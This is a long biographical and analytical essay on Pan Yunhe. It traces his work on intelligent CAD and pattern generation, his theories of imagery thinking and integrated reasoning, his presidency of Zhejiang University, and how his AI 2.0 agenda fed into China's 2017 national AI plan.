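# Pan Yunhe: from computer art to AI 2.0

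## Pan Yunhe's career and the offices he held

Pan Yunhe (潘云鹤, born 4 November 1946) is a Chinese computer scientist, a former president of Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and a former executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering (CAE), the national academy that honours engineers and advises the government. He matters to Chinese AI policy because of "AI 2.0", a research agenda that he named in 2016. It underlies the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's page for *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a volume that came out of the AI 2.0 project, Pan proposed and led the project and had a pivotal part in drafting the national plan. He first trained in architecture, and his first programs designed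 decorative patterns.

| Date | Event or post |
|---|---|
| 1970 | Degree in architecture, Tongji University, Shanghai |
| 1978 | Enters He Zhijun's AI programme at Zhejiang University |
| 1981 | Master's degree in computer science; joins the teaching staff |
| 1986–1988 | Visiting scholar at Carnegie Mellon and UCLA |
| May 1995 to summer 2006 | President of Zhejiang University |
| 1997 | Election to the CAE |
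| September 1998 | Merger of four Hangzhou universities |
| June 2006 to June 2014 | Executive vice-president of the CAE |
| March 2013 to March 2018 | Director of the Foreign Affairs Committee, Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference |
| 2016 | AI 2.0 paper |

### From architecture to artificial intelligence

Pan returned to study eight years after earning his architecture degree. In 1978 the computer scientist He Zhijun was founding a computer science department at Zhejiang University, with AI as its main field. He Zhijun immediately recruited five graduate students in AI, including Pan. In People's Daily's *什么？1978年，就有“人工智能专业”了？* (2026), an article on those first AI students, Pan recalls that the public had scarcely heard of artificial intelligence and that he knew only that it was a new way of using computers.

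On this evidence, AI research in China around 1980 consisted of a few people starting almost from nothing. The new department still had large ambitions, and according to Zhejiang University's *Cracking the code* (2025), it put the theory of AI and the design of a new generation of computers at the top of its programme. That programme isn't evidence of results, and the university, writing during an AI boom, has an interest in having been early. But the admission of five students in 1978 and Pan's memory of his own ignorance seem more credible, because the first is modest and specific and the second is unflattering.

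Moving from architecture to computing was also a bigger step than it would have been at many Western universities. China had reorganised its universities on Soviet lines after 1952, and *China widens its red road* (Wang, 1998) describes many of them as having become professional colleges that taught one cluster of disciplines. Some covered no more than a single department would elsewhere. Chinese academics came to see this narrowness as a problem only after 1978, when Deng Xiaoping opened the country and they renewed contact with North America and Europe.

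Pan chose to work where computing and design overlap. Computer-aided design (CAD) means using a program to draw and alter the plans of a product or building. An ordinary CAD program stores lines and dimensions, so if an architect draws a bedroom without a window, the program leaves it that way. An intelligent CAD program also includes some knowledge of the trade, such as the rule that bedrooms need windows, and uses inference to propose designs of its own. Computer art is the use of programs to create pictures or decorative designs, which in Pan's case were mainly patterns for cloth, paper and plastic.

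A program of either kind needs a knowledge representation, which is the form in which an AI system stores what it knows. One form is a rule, such as "if a room is a bedroom, give it a window". Another is a graph, where points stand for things and lines for the relations between them. A third is the weights of a neural network, the many numbers that training adjusts. Each form makes some operations easy and others awkward. A program can chain rules together to reach a conclusion, but the shapes and patterns designers regularly work with, such as the curve of a vase or the look of a woven border, are hard to describe with rules.

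Pan took his master's degree in 1981 and stayed at the university, rising from lecturer to professor. He wrote his first pattern program in 1982. City University of Hong Kong's *潘雲鶴院士 (Academician Pan Yunhe)*, a profile of Pan as a visiting scholar, lists later systems for creating art patterns, producing advertisements, laying out buildings and planning pipelines. The building layouts were close to the work Tongji had trained him for. Biographical notes, including those from China Vitae, a database of Chinese officials, and Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan*, regularly describe him as a pioneer of intelligent CAD and computer art in China. Their wording is so similar that they probably derive from a single text, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

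From 1986 to 1988 Pan was a visiting scholar in the United States, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and at the University of California, Los Angeles. His host was Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, a specialist in speech recognition who later won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Pan's reputation in China grew after he returned, and in 1991 the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen wrote to praise his work. He also took on administrative posts. The University of Macau's *講者簡介 Speaker Profile* lists him as head of the computer science department, vice-president of his university, and director of two institutes, one for artificial intelligence and one for modern industrial design, which reflect his interests.

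### President of Zhejiang University

Pan succeeded Lu Yongxiang as president in May 1995 and served for eleven years. City University of Hong Kong dates the end of his term to August 2006, while other biographies give June. The largest event of his presidency was the merger of Zhejiang University with Hangzhou University, Zhejiang Agricultural University and Zhejiang Medical University on 15 September 1998.

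The merger was partly a reunion, since all four institutions descended from the Qiushi Academy, a nineteenth-century school whose name means "seeking truth", according to Worldwide Universities Network's *Zhejiang University*. In 1948 the old university had seven schools and 25 departments, according to China Daily's *Growth of the university* (2017), but the national reorganisation of 1952 broke up that range of subjects. By the 1990s many Chinese academics wanted the broad university back, both to improve teaching and to gain economies of scale. But mergers were hard to arrange. Ministries did not want to lose the specialised universities they controlled, and the authorities had rejected a proposal to merge two neighbouring universities in Nanjing. Wang, who chaired the East Asian Institute at the National University of Singapore, could cite only one earlier merger of major institutions,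 in Chengdu about four years before, and had found many matters there still unsettled when he visited.

Pan was president throughout the Hangzhou merger, but it would be a mistake to credit the plan to any one man, particularly him. The State Council had to approve the merger, and Wang's article, written two months afterwards, does not mention Pan. Wang writes instead about the Communist Party secretary whom the authorities had chosen to run the new university, formerly a senior Party official in Hong Kong. He took the appointment of a tough political manager to be China's way of getting such a merger started. He questioned whether a man with little experience of modern universities should be in charge, and whether a university of more than 40,000 students would teach any better or merely save the authorities some money.

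The university then regrouped the schools of the four old institutions into 20 and looked outside for deans. In *Zhejiang University announces new deans*, Hu (2001) reported appointments to 11 of the schools. Six of the new deans were academicians, members of one of China's two national academies. The economist Gao Shangquan became dean of the school of management, and Li Guojie, a computer scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became dean of information technology and engineering.

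The university made computing an early priority. Even before the merger it had adopted the slogan "four universities merge, the network goes first" and put tens of millions of yuan into a programme to connect the campuses, run the university's business online and develop distance teaching. The network centre reviewed its progress in December 2004 in *浙江大学校园网络建设和信息化成就*, published by CERNET, the national education network. By then a 54-kilometre fibre ring joined six campuses, with another 150 kilometres of fibre inside them. The network had more than 36,000 computers for a little over 40,000 full-time students and 8,400 staff, or roughly three machines for every four people. Since 1999 the university had also spent more than 20 million yuan on converting over 250 rooms into networked multimedia classrooms.

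These figures measure equipment, so Wang's question about quality remains open. The university that had emerged did have a large share of postgraduates. Of its "over 40,000" students in 2004, nearly 5,000 were working for doctorates and nearly 11,000 for master's degrees, together a little under two fifths of the total. That total had hardly changed from the figure Wang gave in 1998.

During this period, Zhejiang University, with the graduate school of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the Chinese half of a joint China–US digital library to put a million books online for the public. Carnegie Mellon, where Reddy had been Pan's host, led the American half. In the 2004 document that CERNET published, Zhejiang University's own network centre counted the library as part of Project 211, the state programme to build up leading universities, and described it as the first Project 211 project to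 bring in foreign capital. The Computer History Museum lists the "intelligent library" among the concepts it credits to Pan, so his interest in the project went beyond his administrative duties as president.

Pan directed the industrial design institute, which shows that he cared about design, but there is little evidence of a university-wide design policy. According to City University of Hong Kong's account of his views, he thought artists and scientists should spend time together because artists excel at thinking in images and scientists at logic, strengths he saw as opposed but complementary. He also found symmetry, harmony and economy in both calligraphy and scientific formulas, and compared running script, a semi-cursive style of handwriting, to a tango.

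Students at the university could mix subjects in Pan's time. In the "mixed class" of its honours college, undergraduates spend two years on a broad foundation in science and two on a course of their own choosing. Huang Xiaohuang and Chen Hang met there as students in 2003. Huang joined a computer graphics laboratory, and the two later founded the company Manycore Tech. The university tells their story with pride but does not credit Pan with the scheme. Pan is more firmly linked to a research team that works on cross-media computing, in which programs handle text, images, sound and video together. He and his colleague Zhuang Yueting began to build the team around 2000, according to Zhejiang University's *浙江大学跨媒体模型协同计算团队*. Cross-media intelligence became one of the themes of AI 2.0 in 2016.

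### The Chinese Academy of Engineering

The CAE elected Pan an academician in 1997, while he was running the university. In June 2006 he moved to Beijing as the CAE's executive vice-president, the deputy who handles daily business, and served until June 2014 under presidents Xu Kuangdi and Zhou Ji. The post carried the rank of a government minister. During these years he was also an alternate member of the Communist Party's 17th Central Committee, a non-voting role that let him attend the committee's full meetings.

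Academicians have more prestige than power. Existing members elect new ones, and the title is the highest honour open to an engineer in China, so people listen to those who hold it. Academicians can propose a study, gather colleagues to carry it out, and send recommendations to the government under the academy's name. They cannot fund a research programme, give orders to a ministry or adopt a national plan, because those decisions belong to the State Council and its ministries. Hu described both national academies as think tanks, which fits the CAE well because it influences policy largely through advice. It has no network of laboratories comparable to that of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which runs research institutes such as the computing institute from which Li Guojie came to Hangzhou.

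Pan's AI 2.0 paper appeared in 2016, two years after he left the vice-presidency. The only senior office he still held was director of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body of Party members, other parties and prominent individuals. He held that post from March 2013 to March 2018. It gave him no authority over science spending, so he could not have ordered AI 2.0 himself. It went forward as a CAE consulting project, a kind of study that academicians are entitled to propose. His past offices must still have helped, because after eight years near the top of the academy, at a minister's rank, he knew how its advice reached the government and whom to approach.

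### Advisory roles since 2017

Pan's later posts are advisory as well. The most important is head of the strategic advisory committee for new-generation AI, a group of experts that advises the government on the field covered by the 2017 plan. The University of Macau, the Computer History Museum and Schweitzer Online all list him in this role. Schweitzer Online also lists him as chair of the China Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance, chair of an alliance for innovation in design, and director of an advisory group on AI under the Ministry of Education. The University of Macau also lists him as president of the China Association of Inventions and deputy director of an expert committee on strategic emerging industries.

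These three biographies are undated. They are good evidence that Pan has held the posts at some time, but not that he still holds all of them at the end of 2026, when he is 80.

Pan remains active in the field. In 2025 a programme for training AI students won the top class of Zhejiang province's award for achievements in higher education, and Pan is listed first among the fifteen recipients. In June 2026 People's Daily described him as still working on unexplored parts of AI research.

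## Pattern-design programs and the theory of thinking in images

### The 1982 pattern program

*Computer Aided Creation System of Art Patterns* (Pan 1982) described Pan's first pattern program as an attempt to apply AI to decorative design. He wanted a system that could quickly produce many different designs and build up its own stock of patterns by learning. The program ran on a Cromemco CS-2 microcomputer with a colour monitor.

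The CS-2 was an American 8-bit machine that typically had 64 kilobytes of memory. One picture of 256 by 256 dots in 16 colours would have filled half of that. With so little memory, it makes sense to store small motifs and some knowledge of how to arrange them, and to build each full design only when someone asks for it.

In *基于特征线段综合的图案元素生成*, a paper on generating pattern elements, Zhang, Lu and Pan (2001) later explained how the pattern systems from Pan's group did this. The basic unit is the element, a single piece of raw material for a pattern, which the program stores either as lines and curves or as a grid of dots. An artist draws the elements and enters them into a library. The designers then define composition knowledge, which covers how elements go together, and the program uses the elements and this knowledge to generate patterns. It can enlarge, shrink, rotate or slant an element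 while doing so. The 1982 program may well have been simpler.

A hypothetical library of 20 flowers, 10 borders and 15 layouts gives 20 × 10 × 15 = 3,000 designs from only 45 stored items. However, the same 20 flowers would keep recurring.

A drawing program would leave all those choices to the user. In textiles, computers were useful with or without intelligence. *提花织物纹制CAD/CAM系统* describes a system that engineers at another Zhejiang University institute built for jacquard looms, which follow punched cards to weave a picture into the cloth. The system scanned an existing sample, let an operator correct the image on screen, turned it into weaving data and punched the cards. It saved a great deal of handwork, but the design came from whoever had made the sample. *纺织花型准备系统* describes a system for woven and printed cloth that also created new patterns. It extracted the outlines of source material,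 stored them in compressed form, and generated patterns by random variation within limits set by a mathematical model.

These are builders' descriptions of their own systems. They show that pattern programs could fit into a mill's work, but not whether many mills used them or how widely Pan's own programs spread.

### Why design was hard for symbolic AI

Most AI of the 1980s was symbolic, relying on statements and rules. This works well where experts can say what they know, as they can for part of pattern design. One way to capture that part is with a grammar. *立体感图案智能CAD的原理*, on patterns that give an illusion of depth, treats making a pattern like making a sentence. Just as a sentence breaks down into phrases and words, a pattern breaks down into sub-patterns, elements and strokes, and the program uses inference to form each of them. The grammar is "fuzzy", which means that a rule can apply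 to a degree. Pan also worked on this approach, and in 1996 he, Lu Weilin and Jiang Jiandong published a pattern-generating mechanism based on fuzzy grammar.

A grammar can put a lotus in the middle of a ceiling and a border around it, but it helps much less with deciding what the lotus should look like, whether the whole design is balanced, or why one lotus looks like Tang dynasty work and another doesn't. A specialist may see the answer at a glance and still be unable to write down the conditions. Neural networks learn from examples and so don't need written conditions, but they were not yet a practical solution. *符号-神经网络系统的研究*, a paper from before the deep-learning era, names human vision as a case that pure symbol processing handles badly, but also says that networks learned inefficiently and took too long to train. It proposes a hybrid of the two.

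Jian, Li and Pan took a different approach in *Simulation of Thinking in Images in Pattern Design* (1999). They argued that design calls on association, intuition and inspiration, which traditional AI methods could not handle. Drawing on experiments in the psychology of vision, they proposed to represent a composition by its content and to reason about it with a two-dimensional matrix, or grid. They built this into a prototype that created patterns in the style of the decorative art of Dunhuang, a site of Buddhist cave temples in north-western China.

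A grid handles position better than a list of statements does. In a list, "the bird is left of the flower" and "the flower is left of the vase" are two separate facts, and the program needs a rule to work out that the bird is left of the vase. On a grid, placing the objects to match the first two facts also establishes the third. But this doesn't bring a program anywhere near inspiration, which Jian and colleagues also counted as part of the problem.

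### Imagery thinking and the 1991 argument

Imagery thinking (*xingxiang siwei*) is reasoning with mental pictures instead of words or symbols. Chinese writers often use the term more broadly, for nearly all thought that isn't logic. The 1999 paper also uses it broadly when it counts inspiration as imagery thinking, but Pan's main argument supports only the narrower meaning.

He published that argument in 1991, in the Chinese journal *Pattern Recognition and Artificial Intelligence*, and summarised it much later. In Pan (2020), in *Multiple Knowledge Representation of Artificial Intelligence*, he began from the psychology of the 1970s. Laid out as premises, with the third made explicit, the argument runs:

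1. Human long-term memory holds two kinds of content, which Pan calls scene and semantic. He takes this from the psychologist Endel Tulving.
2. People may encode information in memory in two forms in parallel, as words and as mental images. This comes from another psychologist, Allan Paivio.
3. People can turn what they find in an image into a verbal proposition, a statement in words.
4. The verbal system cannot produce every verbal proposition from what it already holds. Many can come only from the imagery system.
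5. So a program that has only verbal knowledge will miss these propositions, and AI needs a way to represent images as well.

The first premise uses Tulving's distinction loosely. Tulving distinguished semantic memory, for general facts, from episodic memory, for events a person has lived through. The usual Chinese term for episodic memory translates literally as "scene memory", which makes it sound more pictorial than Tulving meant. But Pan doesn't need Tulving, because he can reach the third premise from Paivio's two codes alone.

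The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Someone who pictures a capital N and turns it on its side finds a Z. Few people have ever learned this as a fact, and an ordinary description of the letter isn't quite enough to work it out. When the letter is turned, "two upright strokes joined by a slanting one" becomes "two level strokes joined by a slanting one", which fits a Z and its mirror image equally well.

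A more exact description does yield the proposition, however. Put the N in a square with corners numbered 0 and 1, and it is a line through (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). A quarter-turn clockwise moves each point (x, y) to (y, 1 − x), giving (0,1), (1,1), (0,0) and (1,0), and a line through those points is a Z. A program could do this without a picture. So whether the proposition can come "only" from an image depends on what counts as verbal. Pan is right about many cases if the verbal system means the sort of description people give in words, but the premise is false if that system includes any set of symbols, such as coordinates.

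Psychologists had been arguing over a closely related point since the 1970s. Zenon Pylyshyn held that the mind always stores and works on something like a description, and that the experience of picturing something tells us little about the form in which the mind stores it. Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images are depictions, whose parts have the same spatial relations as the parts of the thing depicted. His evidence included experiments in which people took longer to scan a greater distance across an imagined map. Pylyshyn replied that people know how long such a scan would take in real life and unintentionally reproduce the delay. Kosslyn later turned to brain imaging, which showed activity during imagery in areas of the visual cortex that are laid out like a map of the visual field. Pylyshyn did not accept that this settled the matter. The psychologist John Anderson had argued in 1978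 that timing experiments could never settle it, because a theory based on descriptions can predict the same times if it assumes suitable processes.

If Pylyshyn is right that there is only one underlying code, Pan's second premise is doubtful as a claim about the mind. The engineering case still mostly holds, because a program doesn't have to copy the brain, and in practice it matters a great deal whether a representation makes spatial facts easy or hard to retrieve. In *Qualitative Geometric Reasoning*, Lindsay raised the practical question of what it would mean to think directly in visual images and how computer hardware could do it. He noted that AI research on reasoning had given the problem less explicit attention than philosophy and psychology had. Pan's conclusion is therefore stronger as advice about which representation to choose than as a claim about what symbols can never do.

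### Qian Xuesen's letter

The famous scientist Qian Xuesen, then about 80, soon supported the argument in a three-page letter to Pan. In the few lines that People's Daily quotes, Qian wrote that computers can only "calculate" and are utterly stupid. He said the task was to find a point of breakthrough, and told Pan that it was remarkable to have identified one. The newspaper explains the breakthrough as using imagery thinking to make up for what logical reasoning lacks.

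Qian had been thinking along these lines for a decade. He wanted to establish a "science of thinking", one of the eleven departments into which he divided modern science and technology, according to Lu Mingsen's *钱学森与思维科学* (2002). Its three levels were basic science, technical science and engineering, and its subjects included thinking in images, abstract thinking and creative thinking. In May 1985 Qian spoke at the opening of a national symposium on "fifth-generation" computers, Japan's name for its project to build machines around logical inference. In 1990 he told a seminar that AI researchers were still handling very simple problems that hardly deserved to be called intelligence. He thought the way forward was to join people and machines.

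Pan could offer a working program, which the new science badly needed. Others were also trying to make imagery thinking concrete. Dai (1994), in *Thinking with Imagery (Intuitive) and Pattern Recognition by Man Machine Cooperation*, looked for it in diagnosis by doctors of traditional Chinese medicine. Qian's praise is weak evidence that Pan's theory was correct, because Qian already believed that logic was not enough and was looking for people who could act on that belief.

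### Integrated reasoning

The 1991 argument was that a program should work with images, but it did not specify what the program should do with them. In 1996, Pan published a theory of "integrated reasoning" (also translated "synthesis reasoning"), which proposed that the program should produce new forms by combining features of several existing ones. Traditionally, reasoning goes from one or more judgments to a new judgment by deduction, induction or analogy. Pan widened the definition to include going from one or more *things* to a new thing according to rules.

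Zhang and colleagues define integrated reasoning in terms of sources, a constraint and a result. A source is an existing form. The program describes it by its parts, the structure that joins them, and an "influence field" that sets how strongly each part and the structure affect the result. The program uses the sources to construct a space of possible results. If there are *m* sources with *n* parts each, every part has its own space of *m* dimensions, one for the influence of each source. The structure has another such space, so there are *n* + 1 in all. The constraint sets a position in each space, and together those positions determine the result.

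Their simplest example blends two faces. Each has nine parts: two eyes, two ears, hair, nose, mouth, eyebrows and the rest of the face. A number between 0 and 1 sets how closely each part of the new face resembles the first face rather than the second. In the example, the eyes have the value 1, so they come entirely from the first face. The ears have 0.8, the hair and nose 0.6, the mouth and eyebrows 0.4, and the rest of the face 0.2.

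This example, with invented figures, takes a simple weighted average of two vases. Vase A has a body 20 cm wide and a neck 4 cm high. Vase B has a body 10 cm wide and a neck 12 cm high. For each part, the influences of A and B add up to 1.

| Kind of combination | Influence of A on body | Influence of A on neck | Body width | Neck height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 0 | 20 cm | 12 cm |
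| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 cm | 8 cm |
| Unbalanced | 0.75 | 0.25 | 17.5 cm | 10 cm |
| Negative influence of B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 22 cm | 2.4 cm |

The extreme case is replacement, where each part comes whole from one source or the other. A combination is balanced if it treats every part alike and unbalanced otherwise. The definition also allows negative influence, which here pushes the vase away from B and gives an exaggerated version of A.

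It is fair to ask whether this is reasoning. A valid deduction guarantees a true conclusion if its premises are true. Integrated reasoning has no equivalent guarantee, because every position in the space is a possible result, including the ugly ones, and any judgment about which are worth having must come from the constraint. Zhang and colleagues instead defended the model as so simple that anyone can sense from their own thinking that it is right and natural. Pylyshyn distrusted this kind of evidence, and the method is better judged by what it can make.

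### New pattern elements from feature lines

Zhang and colleagues wanted to use integrated reasoning because entering elements into the library took far longer than defining compositions or generating patterns. Artists drew each element with software such as Photoshop, sometimes after drawing it with pen and paper. The job was enormous for a Dunhuang-style system, since the site has 492 decorated caves from nine historical periods, with patterns on ceilings, borders, clothing, haloes, floor tiles and much else. If a design needed the same figure in several poses, artists had to draw each one separately.

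Their solution was to reduce the parts of a picture to feature line segments, which a person draws with a mouse over the important contours. Each line on one picture must have a partner on the other. For every point X in the new picture, the program then finds a matching point X′ in the source picture and copies its colour. With one line, running from P to Q in the new picture and from P′ to Q′ in the source, the steps are:

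1. Find how far along the line X lies, as a fraction of the line's length: u = (X − P)·(Q − P) / |Q − P|².
2. Find how far X lies to one side of the line. This distance is v.
3. Go the same fraction u along the line from P′ to Q′, then the same distance v to the same side. That is X′.

Suppose the line in the new picture runs from (0,0) to (10,0), and the matching line in the source picture runs from (0,0) to (0,10). The point (5,2) lies halfway along the first line and 2 units to its left, so u = 0.5 and v = 2. Halfway along the second line is (0,5), and 2 units to the left of that is (−2,5). The program therefore copies the colour at (−2,5) to (5,2). Repeating this for every point rotates the picture by a quarter turn.

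With several lines, each gives its own X′, and the program takes a weighted average of the shifts from X. A line's weight is (Lᵖ / (a + d))ᵇ, where L is its length, d is its distance from X, and *a*, *b* and *p* are settings. Nearby lines therefore count for more. A value of *a* close to 0 makes points on a line follow it almost exactly, a larger *b* (usually between 0.5 and 2) strengthens the effect of distance, and *p* (between 0 and 1) controls how much extra weight long lines have.

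Thaddeus Beier and Shawn Neely had published the same geometry in 1992 as a technique for morphing, the film effect in which one face gradually changes into another. The 2001 paper adds a use for it in pattern design and an interpretation of it as integrated reasoning.

The researchers took an arm from each of two flying apsaras, the heavenly beings in the Dunhuang murals, and generated the whole movement of an arm sweeping downwards. They also combined a leaf of the Chinese parasol tree with a ginkgo leaf to make a new leaf. *基于综合推理的构图知识生成模型* describes a similar approach to layouts, in which a program combines existing compositions to generate new composition knowledge.

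Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that reducing parts to lines loses some of the information in the picture, that the result depends heavily on how well someone draws the lines, and that they had used only very simple influence fields. The dependence on hand-drawn lines is the most serious weakness for the theory. Before the program could combine two arms, a person had to decide which contours mattered and how they corresponded. In 2001, the user was therefore still doing a large part of what Pan meant by thinking in images.

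## AI 2.0 and its route into national policy

By 2016 Pan thought that AI, like his own pattern programs, had relied too much on people for its material, and that the Internet, phones and sensors could now supply much of it. He made this idea the starting point of AI 2.0.

### What Pan meant by the term

In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) gave what he called a preliminary definition of AI 2.0 as a generation of AI based on a "new information environment" and "new development goals". The environment consists of the Internet, mobile devices, online communities, sensor networks and big data. The goals are society's demands on AI, including intelligent cities, digital economies, intelligent manufacturing and medicine, smart homes and smart vehicles.

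This definition classifies a system by where its information comes from and what people want it for, not by its algorithm. Pan also expected certain technical features, above all machine learning that draws on human knowledge as well as data and is easier to explain. A few weeks later Pan (2017), in *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, put those features first and described AI 2.0 as "more explainable, robust, open, and general". This description is stricter, since an opaque neural network that runs a city's traffic lights meets the 2016 definition but arguably not the 2017 one.

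Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, has used "AI 2.0" differently from Pan since 2023, to mean large models that train once on a vast body of data and then handle many tasks. He uses "AI 1.0" for deep learning in which each model learns one task from its own labelled data. By his definitions, the traffic system would be AI 1.0 if it used an ordinary image classifier, and a chatbot built on a large model is AI 2.0 whatever its purpose.

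### The argument from three failures

Pan uses AI's history to argue for a new generation of AI. He identifies three setbacks in the field's first sixty years and concludes that a mismatch between AI and a changing information environment caused all of them. He accepts that research also drives AI, but holds that the information environment and its social goals are always the stronger drivers.

The earliest setback is the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council. In Pan's summary, Lighthill found work on automation and the central nervous system worthwhile but disappointing, and wanted work on robots cancelled. Pan adds only that AI was then in its infancy. Lighthill put much of the blame on combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. If a program chooses among 10 actions at each step, there are 10 billion possible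 sequences after 10 steps, and 10 billion times as many after 20.

Data can help with this if a program uses it to learn which branches to ignore. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned partly from human games before it beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. But in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger still by playing only against itself. It needed good learning methods and a lot of computing power, and Pan's information environment includes neither.

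Japan's trade ministry began the fifth-generation computer project in 1982. It wanted a machine with 1,000 processing units that would draw inferences in parallel, and by Pan's figures it had spent $850 million by 1992 without a breakthrough on the key technical problems. Pan concludes that innovation and software should lead and hardware should support them. That may well be right, but it has little to do with the information environment. A more common explanation is that the project relied on special machines for logic while ordinary processors were becoming faster and cheaper every year.

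Cyc fits the theory much better. The project began in 1984 as an attempt to write down all of human common sense by hand so that a program could reason with it. (Pan places it at Stanford, but Douglas Lenat, who had taught there, ran it at a research consortium in Texas.) In Pan's account, search engines and big data then overtook Cyc and showed that programs should acquire knowledge from their environment automatically. But Cyc also faced the difficulty that people know a great deal they can't put into statements, a problem Pan knew from pattern design.

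Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave China's legislators a rival account of AI's setbacks to Pan's. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, blamed several of AI's downturns on unrealistic goals. After the successes of the 1950s, researchers promised too much and then failed at basic tasks, such as getting a machine to prove that the sum of two continuous functions is continuous. Tan linked the slump of the mid-1980s to expert systems, which Pan's list of setbacks leaves out. These programs, which imitate a specialist's decisions, worked only in narrow fields, lacked common sense and were hard to supply with knowledge.

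The best evidence for Pan's view is a case he mentions only in passing, Google's purchase of Geoffrey Hinton's small company in 2013. The year before, Hinton and two students had won an image-recognition contest with a type of neural network from the 1980s. It succeeded partly because of new data, over a million photographs taken from the web and labelled by online workers. But the network also needed graphics processors, and Hinton had kept working on the idea for decades while it was out of fashion. So a richer information environment was necessary for this advance but not sufficient. Pan's three hand-picked failures aren't enough to support his "consistently" and "always", especially since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 with almost none of the new environment.

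### Four changes and a third space

Even if Pan is wrong about the past, the environment may have changed enough to call for a new research agenda. He lists four changes.

- **Information environment:** Phones, wearable devices, vehicles and sensors now report constantly on people and their surroundings.
- **Social demand:** Hospitals, factories, cities and carmakers want AI, so academic curiosity no longer sets the direction.
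- **Goals:** Researchers once wanted a computer to simulate human intelligence. They now also want systems that combine people with machines, organise crowds over a network, or help to run something as complex as a city.
- **Data:** AI relies increasingly on large collections of data in several media, which Pan thinks will challenge the Turing test, with its reliance on symbols.

He sums up the first change as a move from two "spaces", the physical world and human society, to three, including cyberspace. A traffic jam used to involve only roads and drivers. Now the drivers' phones also report their speeds, a mapping service works out where the jam is, and some drivers follow its advice to take another road, which changes the traffic again. A program can therefore learn about the physical world without someone describing it, and can also influence it.

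This is useful as a description but weaker as an argument. People kept records and acted on them long before computers, and calling cyberspace a space doesn't show that AI needs new theory. The change in goals is a stronger argument, because a machine that imitates one person is the wrong thing to build if the aim is a better-run city.

### Five directions and their roots in Pan's work

Pan divides the research into five directions. One of them, big-data intelligence, means turning data into knowledge and knowledge into action. One of his examples is DeepMind's software for Google's data centres, which controls 120 variables, such as fans and windows, and by his account improved power efficiency by 15 per cent. He also writes that it saved "hundreds of billions of dollars", which can't be right, since Google's parent company had revenue of only about $75 billion in 2015.

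Two of Pan's earlier interests, digital libraries and knowledge centres, led towards AI 2.0. The million-book digital library had turned printed pages into data, and the obvious next step was to extract what the books contained. Knowledge centres take that step by collecting engineering data and literature and offering them as a service. UNESCO set up an international knowledge centre at the CAE in 2014.

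Internet crowd intelligence combines the efforts of many people online. In EyeWire, a game from Princeton University, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries coloured in images of retinal tissue to trace how nerve cells connect. None of Pan's earlier projects closely resembles this, and his examples, which include Wikipedia and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, are other people's projects.

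Cross-media intelligence means perceiving, learning and drawing inferences across several media at once. A program that writes a description of a video is a simple example. This direction is the most clearly Pan's own. In 2008 he, Zhuang Yueting and two colleagues published a method of cross-media retrieval, in which the query and the results can be in different media. The method starts from documents whose parts share a meaning, such as a web page with a photograph of a tiger and a recording of its roar. It links similar documents in a graph and uses the links to place pictures, sounds and text in one common space. A user can then submit a recording of a roar and get back photographs of tigers, including some from documents that had no sound.

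Pan also asks for research in this direction on "synthesis inference", the integrated reasoning of his 1996 theory. He names innovative design and digital creativity among the applications.

In hybrid-augmented intelligence, people and machines solve problems together better than either does alone, as when a surgeon works with a robot. Pan's formula is "1 + 1 > 2". This is a high standard, because if a surgeon and a robot do slightly worse together than the robot does alone, they form a hybrid system but not an augmented one. The idea of combining people and machines was already familiar in China because Qian Xuesen had recommended it in 1990.

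Autonomous systems are machines that act without constant control, such as driverless cars and unmanned aircraft. Pan contrasts them with robots that copy living bodies. He says most of those robots failed in use, and cites the American army's four-legged "mechanical mule". He thought automating existing machinery was cheaper and easier, and that it was especially important for Chinese manufacturers to understand this. Four-legged robots have done better since then, and one of their best-known makers, Unitree, is based in Hangzhou. The autonomous systems direction draws little on Pan's own research.

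All five could be applied in intelligent cities, which Pan had also worked on. By his count, more than 330 Chinese cities were already building one. He lists seven earlier achievements that AI 2.0 should incorporate: innovative design, cross-media computing, image coding, Chinese character recognition, knowledge centres, intelligent cities and intelligent libraries. He had worked in five of these fields himself. The agenda was broader than his own work, but he had clearly included most of that work in it.

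### From the academy to the State Council

The CAE approved "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China" as a major consulting project on 21 December 2015, according to lecture slides from Beijing Normal University (2019). AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol almost three months later, so the match can't have prompted the project, although it must have made officials more receptive. Pan also led the part on big-data AI, with his Zhejiang University colleague Chen Chun as executive deputy.

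The government received a proposal for a major national AI programme in July 2016, and the central leadership quickly agreed and ordered a plan. At a press briefing, Li Meng, the vice-minister of science and technology, attributed the proposal to Xu Kuangdi "and other academicians" (State Council Information Office, 2017). Pan had served under Xu when Xu was president of the CAE.

In late August, Tan Tieniu also publicly called for a plan to guide Chinese AI for a decade or longer, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016).

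On 1 September the CAE held the founding meeting of an expert committee. The science ministry had commissioned the academy to draft a strategy for AI up to 2030, and the experts planned to work on big data, group intelligence, cross-media reasoning, hybrid intelligence, unmanned systems and new applications, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). The government had therefore already taken up Pan's five directions when his paper introduced them to outsiders at the end of December, in the CAE's own journal.

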